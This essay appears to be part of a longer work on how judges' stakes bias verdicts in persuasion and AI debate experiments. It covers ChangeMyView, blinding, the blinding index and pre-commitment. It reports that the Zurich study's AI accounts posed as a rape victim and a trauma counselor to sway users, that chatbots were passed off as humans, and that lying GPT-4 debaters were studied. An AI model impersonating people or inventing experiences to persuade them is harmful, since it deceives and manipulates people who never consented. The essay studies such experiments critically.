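Reddit's forum ChangeMyView has collected public reports of changed minds since 2013. People post an opinion with their reasons, and others try to change their view. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why their view changed. A program confirms the deltas and ranks users by how many they have earned. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues used more than 18,000 of these discussions to study persuasion, partly because posters themselves report that their minds changed and credit a particular argument.

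The forum gives posters a stake in changing their minds, or at least in seeming able to. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) lists submission rules that require posters to personally hold the view and be open to changing it. In Econlib's *Change My View* (2015), a moderator says the team enforces rules about civility and open-mindedness and removes many things at its own discretion. A poster who rejects every reply can therefore appear to be breaking the rules. Awarding a delta is the easiest way to show openness, and it requires only a short explanation. Participants in an ordinary persuasion study may hide a change of mind to avoid looking gullible, but admitting one is considered polite on ChangeMyView.

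This pressure evidently has limits, because Tan and colleagues found that most discussions ended without a delta from the original poster. After five rounds with the poster, a challenger had almost no chance of earning one. Posters who were only being polite would presumably give in eventually, so many deltas probably reflect something the poster found convincing.

Deltas don't show how much the poster's view changed. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from modifications, in which posters qualify their position, and from concessions, in which they acknowledge a good point without really changing their minds. All three can earn a delta. One poster, who argued that teachers in hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, gave deltas to someone who warned that this would cause resentment and to someone who suggested raising every teacher's pay. The poster didn't say the original idea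 was wrong when giving either delta. Each change might have been 5 points or 50 on a 100-point slider.

OpenAI has used the forum in a way that avoids the posters' stake. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the company tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. Hired raters scored how persuasive they found replies written by models and by forum users. These raters hadn't posted opinions of their own and had no moderators to satisfy, but they were judging how well a reply argued against somebody else's view, not whether it changed their own.

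### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the live forum without telling anyone. Their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers four months from November 2024 to March 2025. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it appeared under an account that looked like a person's.

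The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalized version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
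|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Unlike people answering a survey, posters didn't know they were in a study, so they couldn't adjust their answers to please the researchers. They still felt the forum's pressure to be open-minded, but that pressure applied to replies from humans too, so it can't easily explain a sixfold difference.

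The comparison with humans is less fair than it looks. The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. Posters who get angry or refuse to engage are probably more likely to delete their posts or have moderators remove them, and they are less likely to award deltas. The 3 percent figure covers the community's direct replies in general. A better comparison would have used human replies to the same 478 posts.

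The deletions alone probably don't explain the result, although they could account for much of its size. If the three versions had equal numbers of posts, the AI earned about 70 deltas on the surviving posts. If every deleted post is counted as a failure, its success rate across all 1,061 posts was 6.6 percent, which is still more than twice the human rate.

The AI accounts also had an advantage over honest users because they could invent personal experience. Retraction Watch reports that they posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A poster who changes their mind because of such a person's experience is responding reasonably to invented evidence. The persona may also make it harder to refuse, since telling a rape victim that their argument failed is harder than telling an anonymous debater. The forum's pressure would then be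 stronger for some AI replies than for most human ones, so it would no longer cancel out in the comparison.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and many users were furious. It had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and nobody had consented to take part. The accounts had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The university said it had formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* then reported that Reddit's top lawyer was considering legal action and that the university now said the results would not be published.

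Even without the scandal, the experiment would not have answered the main question. The researchers couldn't ask posters afterwards how much their views had changed or whether the change had lasted, because asking would have revealed the study.

### Votes before and after a debate

Public debates often let the audience decide who won by voting before and after the debate. In the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, the side that gains support between the two votes wins. In June 2023 the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most voters in the second vote still agreed with their opponents.

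Counting the change in votes makes sense, because otherwise the side that was more popular before the debate would usually win. But it also lets partisans in the audience inflate their side's gain. A supporter who votes for the motion both before and after the debate adds nothing to that gain, while one who votes against it first and for it afterwards adds one vote, as much as someone the debate converted.

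Suppose 1,000 people vote, and 650 of them agree with the motion before the debate and 640 after it. The opponents should win by one percentage point. But if 30 of the motion's supporters, just 3 percent of the voters, vote against it the first time and honestly the second time, the counts show 620 supporters and then 640. The motion's side appears to have gained two points and wins.

The same arithmetic applies to the vote on AI. If three in every 100 voters had opposed the motion all along but pretended to support it at first, they would have produced the whole change. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and most audience members probably don't plan that far ahead, but we can't distinguish it from persuasion using only the totals from the two votes.

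Early departures can also change the result, even if everyone votes honestly. If 670 of 1,000 people support the motion in the first vote, and 90 of those supporters go home before the second, support falls from 67 percent to just under 64. Organizers could solve this by matching each person's two ballots and counting only people who voted twice. But matching wouldn't expose the strategic voters, because their ballots would look like ordinary conversions.

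Large swings are much more reliable, because more than 200 people out of 1,000 would have to misstate their first vote to reverse a true swing of 20 points. A three-point swing is weak evidence about who argued better, and even weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Bettors who announce their own results

When a question is about the world, other people can correct a biased verdict. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 about how soon AI could draw complicated scenes. He chose five prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. He would win if, by June 2025, an AI system got every detail right for three of the five prompts, with ten attempts at each prompt.

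Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's model Imagen. The model didn't generate images of people at the time, so the pictures showed robots. Readers objected to that substitution and to some of the details, and he withdrew his claim and reopened the bet. In 2025 he again announced that he had won, based on pictures from a newer OpenAI model.

Alexander probably had less at stake in the $100 than in his public prediction of rapid progress, which winning a three-year bet in three months would have strikingly confirmed. The terms provided for an outside judge in case of disagreement, but Alexander announced the first verdict himself. His later success doesn't make that verdict correct, because the question in 2022 was whether those particular pictures met the conditions.

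The mistake was easy to correct because the pictures were public. If Alexander had bet that he would find AI art moving by 2025 and declared after three months that he did, readers could not have checked his claim.

The rules of a prediction market can create the same conflict of interest. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, the person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves, and may also trade on it. Traders therefore have to predict the creator's decision as well as the event. Suppose a question has a 25 percent chance of ending in a clear "yes," a 55 percent chance of a clear "no" and a 20 percent chance of an arguable result. If traders expect the creator to resolve arguable cases as "no," a "yes" share is worth 25 percent of its full payout. If they notice that the creator owns many "yes" shares, they may expect those cases to resolve as "yes"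 instead, which would raise the share's value to 45 percent without any news about the event.

A market creator who resolves a question about their own mind can also influence the answer. Someone who owns "no" shares in "Will I be convinced by the end of the year that AI is an existential threat?" has a reason to avoid the best arguments that it is. They could then resolve the market honestly even though their stake had determined the outcome.

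### Scoring people against later reports

Some questions have no answer key and no trustworthy person to settle them. In 2023 Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a self-resolving market for these cases. People report probabilities in turn, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market has a fixed probability of ending. The last report is treated as the correct answer, and most of the earlier participants earn money according to how well they predicted it. The last few receive a flat payment because nobody comes after them.

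Let r be someone's report and q the last one. With two possible answers, the score is

q × log₂(r) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − r).

Each person's payment depends on how much their report's score improves on the previous report's, so repeating the previous number earns nothing extra.

The last report in this market serves as a noisy answer key. Honest reporting can give a judge the best expected score because a rational judge's belief matches the average belief they expect better-informed people to hold. Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure that a claim is true, and expects later participants to know everything the judge knows and more. The new information might take the last report up to 80 percent or down to 40. If the judge thinks these are equally likely, the average is 60 percent. A judge who expected an average of 70 percent should already believe 70. Reporting 60 percent gives an expected score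 of about −0.97, while exaggerating to 80 percent lowers it to about −1.12.

This could be useful for debates on questions that nobody can yet check. Later judges could spend more time on the transcript or consult other experts, and earlier judges would earn the most by predicting what a more careful reader would conclude. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is very nearly the best strategy for everyone, provided they all expect the others to be truthful.

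That condition is also the main weakness. If participants expect the last person to say 90 percent whatever the evidence, they all do best by saying 90 percent too. A shared stake can create this expectation. In a market of researchers who want debate to succeed, each might correctly predict that the next will call an ambiguous result a success, and they would earn good scores for predicting one another's allegiance. A participant with a large bet elsewhere may also accept a worse score to move the final report.

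The market is least suited to questions about one participant's own mind. Suppose the question is whether a debate changed Ana's opinion, and Ana reports first. Later participants have almost no information of their own, so if they trust her, they copy her answer. If she honestly reports 60 percent because she isn't quite sure, the last report will also be 60 percent and her score will be −0.97. If she reports 99 percent or 1 percent and they copy that, her score will be −0.08. She does best by claiming to be certain, and her payment is the same whichever answer she chooses.

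## Blinding the judges

A judge's stake can bias a verdict only if the judge knows which verdict would serve that stake. Blinding withholds this information. A blinded translator who fears an AI system still wants it to do badly, but can't mark it down without knowing which translations it produced.

Researchers can blind a judge by identifying the information that the judge's stake depends on and withholding it. This doesn't require measuring the stake or persuading the judge to set it aside, but it is often harder than it sounds.

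### What researchers can hide

| Hidden from the judge | Stake it disarms |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis | The wish to help the researchers or to see a favorite theory confirmed |
| The condition | Loyalty to a method, such as debate |
| Whether a speaker is human or AI | Pride about conceding to a machine, or fear of losing work to one |
| Which side is correct | The wish to make one method score well |
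| Who the debaters are | Friendship, rivalry and respect for a reputation |

The correct side should be hidden from people who study the transcripts later, as well as from the judges. The four researchers who labeled the causes of mistakes in the NYU sessions read only sessions that had ended in a wrong verdict, so they knew which side was right and that the judge had missed it. Knowing the answer can make an argument the judge missed look more obvious than it was during the session.

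Even temporary secrecy can help, as it did with people's sides in the lawsuit experiments. The NYU team used it for participants' names.

Researchers can't hide the source of every stake. A judge who would hate to learn that masks work can see that the question is about masks. Participants in a persuasion study know what they first answered, so blinding does little to reduce their wish to look consistent.

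### One voice or two

Judges can't be blinded to whether they're judging a debate or a consultancy, even with the labels removed, because they can see whether one expert is speaking or two. Michael and colleagues report that the NYU judges agreed consultancies felt considerably harder to judge, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

Medical researchers' standard answer to this problem is to have someone who doesn't know which treatment a patient received assess the result. For example, a surgeon has to know which operation a patient had, but a colleague who doesn't know can examine the scar. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviews how researchers do this for treatments such as psychotherapy, where the patient and the therapist both know what the treatment was.

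Blinding the assessor works because the assessor examines the result of a treatment without receiving it. In a debate experiment, the result is a judge's belief, which nobody can form without reading the debate. A separate assessor who reads the transcript is therefore more like a second patient, and can tell whether it has one speaker or two, just as the first judge could.

Giving assessors finished transcripts still helps a little, because they can't steer the session, but the transcripts include the first judge's questions. Researchers could instead give assessors a neutral list of the evidence from each session, without saying who presented it. That would hide the condition but also remove the rebuttals, which are the main thing debate adds.

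Hiding the comparison from the judges is more practical. Carro and colleagues gave each of their human judges only one session. A judge who reads a single debate can see that it is a debate, but has no reason to suspect that the researchers are comparing it with consultancy, or to want debate to do better. This design needs more judges because different people judge each method.

The two conditions still differ in other ways. Carro and colleagues' judges read the debates as finished transcripts but questioned the consultant themselves, and people may pay a different kind of attention to a conversation than to a text, whatever result they hope for.

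### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on how much blinding changes results comes from clinical trials. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, one assessor knew who had received the new treatment and another didn't, and both rated the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Most outcomes required some judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

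The researchers compared odds ratios, which are the treated group's odds of failure divided by the control group's. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. An odds ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (uncertainty range 0.43 to 0.96).

Suppose blinded assessors find that treatment failed in 50 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the treated group, which is an odds ratio of 0.67. Multiplying that by 0.64 gives 0.43, which corresponds to a failure rate of 30 percent in the treated group, so a benefit of 10 percentage points would look like one of 20.

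Very few patients can produce a bias like this. In a typical trial, the two assessors agreed on 78 percent of patients, and changing the verdict on 3 percent would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors judged both groups more favorably than blinded assessors did, especially the treated patients. They recorded 18 percent fewer failures in the control groups and 35 percent fewer in the treated groups, so comparing the groups canceled only part of the bias.

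These figures show that knowing the treatment changes assessors' verdicts, but not that having a stake in the outcome is the reason. Even with nothing to gain, an assessor who has read promising reports about a drug may expect patients to improve. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work. They found no clear link between this score and the size of the bias, but with 21 trials they could easily have missed one.

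Eight years later, a much larger study found no clear effect of blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined trials of similar treatments. The researchers compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each meta-analysis. Where assessors rated subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, with a range from 0.86 to 1.18. For the most subjective outcomes it was 1.10, which would mean that unblinded trials showed slightly smaller benefits, but that figure is very uncertain. Hróbjartsson was the senior author of this study too, and the team wrote that the result surprised them.

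When a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients, little besides the blinding could explain a difference between their ratings. But few trials use both, and researchers may be more likely to do so when they already suspect a bias. MetaBLIND covers more ordinary trials, but its blinded and unblinded trials also differ in other ways. For example, unblinded trials may admit a wider range of patients and do less to keep them on the treatment, which would shrink the measured benefit and could hide exaggeration by the assessors. Some blinded assessors may also have found out who got which treatment, and the researchers may have misclassified some trials.

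Moustgaard and colleagues leave open whether these problems explain their result or blinding matters less than people thought, but they still recommend blinding. In other reviews too, comparisons within trials give stronger evidence of exaggeration than comparisons between trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that compared different trials and also got a ratio of 1.01, while the comparisons within trials showed clear exaggeration. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, concludes that unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits, with low certainty based on comparisons between trials and moderate certainty based on comparisons within them.

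The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their uncertainty ranges overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4 to 14 percent would fit both. An average exaggeration near zero is also compatible with a large bias in the minority of trials whose assessors strongly want the treatment to work. In the 2012 study, the ratio for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average as a correction factor.

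Debate verdicts are better protected from bias than most of these medical outcomes, because researchers check them against an answer key. Participants who rate their own opinions in a persuasion study are more like patients who report their own pain. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials, mostly of alternative medicine, that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. The benefits patients reported were 0.56 standard deviations larger without blinding, which would be 14 points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25. Some of that difference may have been real relief from expecting to get better. MetaBLIND's own estimate for patients' reports is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the review's result.

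Hróbjartsson and colleagues also blinded some of their own judgments. The raters judged how subjective each trial's outcome was from copies of the trial reports with the comparison between assessors blanked out. Debate researchers who label the causes of mistakes could similarly remove the verdicts and mix in sessions that the judge got right.

### Does it matter who people think is talking?

Hiding an AI's identity is worth the trouble only if knowing it would change people's answers. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), with 1,601 Americans and four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one policy. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human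 policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no clear difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label (range 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). Among people who believed the label, the gap was 1.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

In the earlier example about pride, judges hid 2 more points of their change in opinion when conceding to a person than to a machine. A difference that size would have made the AI label look 2 points more persuasive, which is outside the range that Gallegos and colleagues found. But an AI label could make a message less convincing and agreement less embarrassing, and the two effects would cancel. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, so most readers had little reason to be embarrassed about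 changing their minds.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an "expert." Both groups talked to GPT-4o, which argued against a belief they already held, either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

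The deception only partly worked. In their comments afterwards, 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. More people also dropped out of that group, 47.5 percent compared with 42.7 percent. The result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

A newer experiment found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours to pass the model off as a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking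 to an AI and by 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person.

But Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 182. If the 87 changed their minds as much as the average person in the AI-label group, the human label's average would be 11 points instead of 13, and its lead would shrink from 6 points to 4. If they didn't change their minds at all, the average would be 9 and the lead would be 2. The researchers acknowledge that the removal may have left the most gullible people in the group.

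Participants also rated the AI as slightly more threatening to their self-image than the supposed human, which counts against the idea that people find it easier to lose an argument to a machine than to a person. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people had become warier of AI since the earlier experiment, and that the source matters more to people when the subject is their own health.

Older results also conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which identical arguments were significantly less persuasive under an AI label, and another in which the label made little difference when the messages suited the reader's personality. Even a difference of 2 to 6 points could matter when comparing human and AI persuaders, since the AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6. Researchers can withhold the source, as they did in that comparison,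 without inventing a journalist.

### How secrets leak

Judges can also work out information they weren't given. In 2024, a team at NYU wanted to test debate with a wider knowledge gap than hiding a story from the judges creates, so it asked people who couldn't program to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce. The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, 10 debates and 10 consultancies. AI models played all the experts.

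The judges had already worked on the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues. They knew both methods before they started and could easily have guessed which one the researchers hoped would win.

The AI models were a bigger problem for blinding. When the team gave the correct and incorrect sides different instructions, their answers differed visibly in style or formatting, so a judge could have learned to identify the incorrect side without following the argument. For the pilots, the team gave both sides the same instructions, but the incorrect side still revealed that it was wrong. One consultant defended a wrong answer by calling the code's logic "abstract" and reading it "metaphorically," which the judge took as a sign that the consultant had no evidence. In a debate, one model called its own answer implausible.

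The judges did so well with consultants that the team dropped the project. The team didn't count this as evidence against debate, because a second debater can improve judges' accuracy only if consultants sometimes fool them. A leak of this kind raises judges' accuracy with both methods and hides any difference between them. This may have happened in the 2023 experiment too. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges did better against GPT-4 when it was lying partly because its clumsy lies revealed which side it was on. Judges will lose that advantage as models get better at lying.

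Carro and colleagues took two precautions against such leaks. They required each debater to follow one consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same position. They also prepared two versions of every debate, with the order of the arguments swapped, so that the correct answer didn't benefit from where it appeared.

### The blinding index

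Researchers can look for leaks by asking judges to guess what they weren't told. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed a way to score the guesses:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all judges.

If 60 of 100 judges guess right, 20 guess wrong and 20 say they don't know, the index is 0.40. The result would be the same if 40 judges knew the secret, 40 guessed and split evenly, and 20 declined to guess. An index of 1 means everyone was right, 0 means right and wrong guesses balanced, and −1 means everyone was wrong. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for success. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while other researchers accept values up to 0.3.

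In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 31 percent of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message and 39 percent thought a human had. An AI had written every message, so the index is −0.08, close to perfect blinding. For Boissin and colleagues' "expert" group, it is −0.24 if we count the unclear comments as "don't know." The negative value shows that the researchers misled people rather than leaving them unsure.

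Researchers calculate the index separately for each group, which can be confusing when most people in both groups make the same guess. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) describe an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients who got real acupuncture thought it was real, as did 36 of 45 who got a fake version. The index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, although neither group could tell the difference. They suggest subtracting the fake group's share of "real" guesses from the real group's, which gives 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05.

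The same subtraction shows how poorly some AI experiments hid the AI. It gives 0.27 (75 − 48 percent) for people's guesses about their opponents in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, and 0.41 (94 − 53 percent) for the advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

"Don't know" answers make the index less reliable. A judge who wants to seem impartial can give that answer every time, which moves the index toward zero. Petroff and colleagues describe a heart trial in which 29 percent of patients at one hospital said they didn't know which treatment they had received, compared with 72 percent at another. The difference was probably due to how the staff asked. Petroff and colleagues recommend making everyone guess.

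The index is also unreliable for small groups. If four of five judges guess right, the index is 0.60, but five people flipping coins would do at least that well about one time in five.

A high index doesn't show why people guessed correctly. Patients may guess from their recovery that they got the real drug, even if nobody leaked anything. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend asking soon after the treatment, before its effects can influence the guess. Debate researchers can't easily do that, because the same arguments that might reveal a secret also change the judge's mind. A judge who found a debate helpful may guess for that reason alone that the researchers wanted debate to win.

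The index also doesn't measure whether the guesses affected any verdicts. Judges who know the hypothesis but don't care about it do no harm, however many there are. Three determined partisans among a hundred judges would barely change the index, yet in the typical medical trial, misjudging 3 percent of patients was enough to produce the whole bias. Comparing the verdicts of judges who guessed right and wrong doesn't establish whether the guesses had an effect, since more attentive judges may be better at both guessing the hypothesis and judging.

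Researchers could test whether knowing the hypothesis biases judges by copying the clinical trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. They would give the same debate and consultancy transcripts to two randomly chosen groups of judges, and tell only one group that the researchers hope debate will win. If debate's lead is larger in that group, the difference shows how much knowing the hypothesis affects the judges. It is better to run this test in a pilot than after the main experiment because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no statistical method can reliably remove the bias afterwards.

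## Fixing the rules before the verdict is known

Blinding doesn't remove every stake, because judges can still see what the question is about. But a judge who wants one side to win has fewer ways to help it if researchers settle some of the rules before anyone knows which answer those rules will favor. This is called pre-commitment.

| Settled in advance | Who is bound | What they can no longer do |
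|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The judge | Change the standard to suit the preferred answer |
| Starting belief | The judge | Misremember or deny a change of mind |
| Analysis plan | The researchers | Pick the comparison that came out well |
| Arbiter | Both sides of a dispute | Rule on their own case or find a friendly referee |

These commitments bind different people, so one can't replace another. A careful analysis plan does nothing about a judge who keeps moving the goalposts.

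### Standards chosen before the candidates

The psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to choose between a man and a woman for jobs such as police chief. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever qualifications the man happened to have, though they didn't see his qualifications as better than those of a woman with the same record. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning which applicant was the man.

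A debate judge can shift standards to suit the conclusion they prefer. Someone who dislikes the conclusion of a small medical trial may decide that small trials prove nothing, then accept an equally small one that supports the other side. A judge who has already said how large a trial needs to be can't do this so easily.

The original hiring bias has not held up well. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), repeated the first of the 2005 experiments with a much larger sample and added material from a 2007 follow-up. Men now slightly favored the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women had no consistent preference. The applicants' gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected men to favor the man. The failed replication is more convincing because Uhlmann, who had reason to want his earlier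 finding to survive, co-wrote the new paper.

Tierney and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on committing to criteria, and they couldn't have learned much from it if there was no longer a bias to remove. The original bias may have been a fluke of small samples, or attitudes may have changed in 15 years. Participants who had been in similar studies were more likely to favor the woman, perhaps because they guessed the purpose and didn't want to look sexist. Whatever the reason, the 2005 result is now weak evidence for committing to criteria.

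Better evidence comes from *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), which had parents and people who expected to become parents evaluate studies comparing day care with care at home. Some of the studies assigned children at random, while others matched similar children statistically. Participants who learned the results first favored whichever method supported what they already believed. Those who had to say which method was more valid before learning the results showed no such pattern, and they changed their minds more.

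But this experiment mostly concerns prior beliefs, which aren't necessarily stakes. Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed the data to separate the two by looking at people who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. These people had a reason to hope that day care was harmless, but their ratings followed their beliefs. Parents who had already made their choice were no more biased than people who were only planning to have children. An earlier, smaller experiment by Uhlmann and two colleagues found that people's judgments followed their hopes instead.

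There is good evidence that committing to criteria in advance can keep judges' prior beliefs from influencing which criteria they use, but little direct evidence that it can prevent a stake in the outcome from doing so. It probably can when the stake would lead judges to change their standard, because they have already fixed it. It can't help when judges keep to their standard but misjudge whether the evidence meets it.

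Committing to rules in advance also has a drawback, because judges can't foresee every kind of argument. In the Pashkov debate, a judge who had promised to trust a character's own words over everything else might have discounted the invoice in the stolen car and stuck with the wrong answer.

Researchers who want judges to commit to rules in advance should make the commitment compulsory. In the experiments by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, more people wanted to keep the freedom to distort their beliefs than wanted to give it up, and the judges who most need to commit may be the least likely to volunteer.

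### Writing down a first estimate

Recording a judge's starting belief lets researchers compare it with the final verdict, and it can also help the judge. Ebersole asked some people to predict their score on a difficult anagram task before doing it, and others to report their prediction afterwards. The predictions written beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who wrote them revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. People who reported a prediction afterwards could move it toward their score without noticing, so they had less of a surprise to learn from.

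A judge who has written down an answer may want to defend it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested something close to this with clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of the show, two contestants each secretly choose to split the prize or steal it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, but if both steal, neither gets anything. Nearly all contestants promise to split, but 46 percent steal.

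In the experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips, estimated the chance that a contestant would steal, and could earn $5 for accuracy. An algorithm had flagged four of the clips as very likely to end in a split or a steal. One group saw each flag before watching the clip, another saw it after watching and thinking of a guess, and a control group saw no flags.

| | Estimated chance of stealing, clips flagged "split" | Estimated chance of stealing, clips flagged "steal" | Gap |
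|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 37.4% | 43.7% | 6 points |
| Advice after own guess | 36.3% | 52.5% | 16 points |
| Advice before own guess | 26.7% | 64.7% | 38 points |

Three out of four flags were correct. Someone who knew this and had nothing else to go on would have answered 25 or 75 percent, depending on the flag, a gap of 50 points. Nobody told the participants how accurate the algorithm was, so their caution was reasonable, but it made their guesses less accurate. On the clips flagged "steal," people guessed right 61 percent of the time when the advice came first, 47 percent when it came second, and 41 percent without advice.

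The people who saw the algorithm's flag after the clip said they had relied mostly on their own judgment, and they thought they were at least as accurate as the algorithm. That fits the idea that they were defending a first answer. But people who saw the flag first watched the clip with it in mind, and may have noticed a shifty glance that the others missed. Letting those who saw the flag afterwards watch the clip again would help separate these explanations. They also only had to think of a guess, and might have stuck to it more firmly if they had typed it in.

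The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether a first estimate makes people more or less willing to change their minds. One difference is that an anagram score is a fact, while a flag is a stranger's advice, which is easy to dismiss. A debater's argument is more like the flag, so asking debate judges for a starting probability probably makes some of them less willing to change their minds.

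That may still be worthwhile when the adviser could be lying. People who take advice before thinking for themselves also adopt its mistakes, and one flag in four was wrong.

Researchers can record their own expectations too. Protzko and Simons (*How do scientists update their beliefs?*, 2019) asked scientists working on large replication projects how strongly they believed in the original effect and how big they thought it was. The scientists answered before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and after seeing the results from all the laboratories. If researchers running a debate experiment did the same, readers could tell whether a researcher who calls a 10-point lead promising had expected 5 points or 30.

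### What an analysis plan leaves open

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting the data. The plan usually names the main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding anyone. Preregistration is mainly meant to stop researchers from running several analyses and presenting only the one that worked. If a team makes four independent comparisons and there is no real difference in any of them, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

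A dated plan is also the simplest way to support a claim like Michael's about which comparison the NYU team had always treated as its main one, because readers can check the claim themselves.

Researchers who preregister a study can still change course. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy registered an experiment on how well people predict the contestants' behavior, found that they did badly, and then registered a second wave to test whether feedback helped. From the two registrations, readers can see which decisions came after which results.

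A plan gives less protection if the data already exist. Tierney and colleagues disclose that they registered their analysis of the child care experiment after Ebersole had collected the data. They could still commit to a method, but a reader has to trust that nobody had looked at the relevant numbers before then.

Vague plans are a bigger problem. A plan to exclude inattentive judges needs a number, such as the minimum time a judge must spend reading a debate. If the plan is only "We will exclude inattentive judges", the researchers can decide later whether reading a debate in four minutes counts as inattentive. If the judges who rushed did badly in debates, a researcher who wants debate to win will be inclined to decide that it does.

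Even a precise plan covers only what happens to the data. It doesn't stop a judge from trying harder in one condition, or a researcher from playing a consultant with unusual enthusiasm. It also can't correct for earlier failures that led to the current design. A team may try five versions of debate in pilots, register the best one and follow the plan perfectly. The final experiment is then a fair test of that version, but the paper's title will probably refer to debate in general.

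### Choosing who decides

If two people who disagree choose an arbiter before either knows how the evidence will turn out, both want someone competent and fair, because neither can tell which bias would help them. After the results are in, each has a reason to prefer a different arbiter. An arbiter who steps in only after a dispute, as in Scott Alexander's bet on AI art, can't prevent a biased first verdict.

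People who bet can also put their money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the arbiter rules. This prevents the loser from refusing to pay, but it doesn't make the loser accept the verdict. In 1870, John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, bet the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace £500 that nobody could show a curve in a stretch of water. Both men deposited their money with a magazine editor. After an experiment on a canal, the editor ruled for Wallace and paid him. Hampden never accepted the result, and a court later let him recover his deposit from the editor because the law didn't enforce bets.

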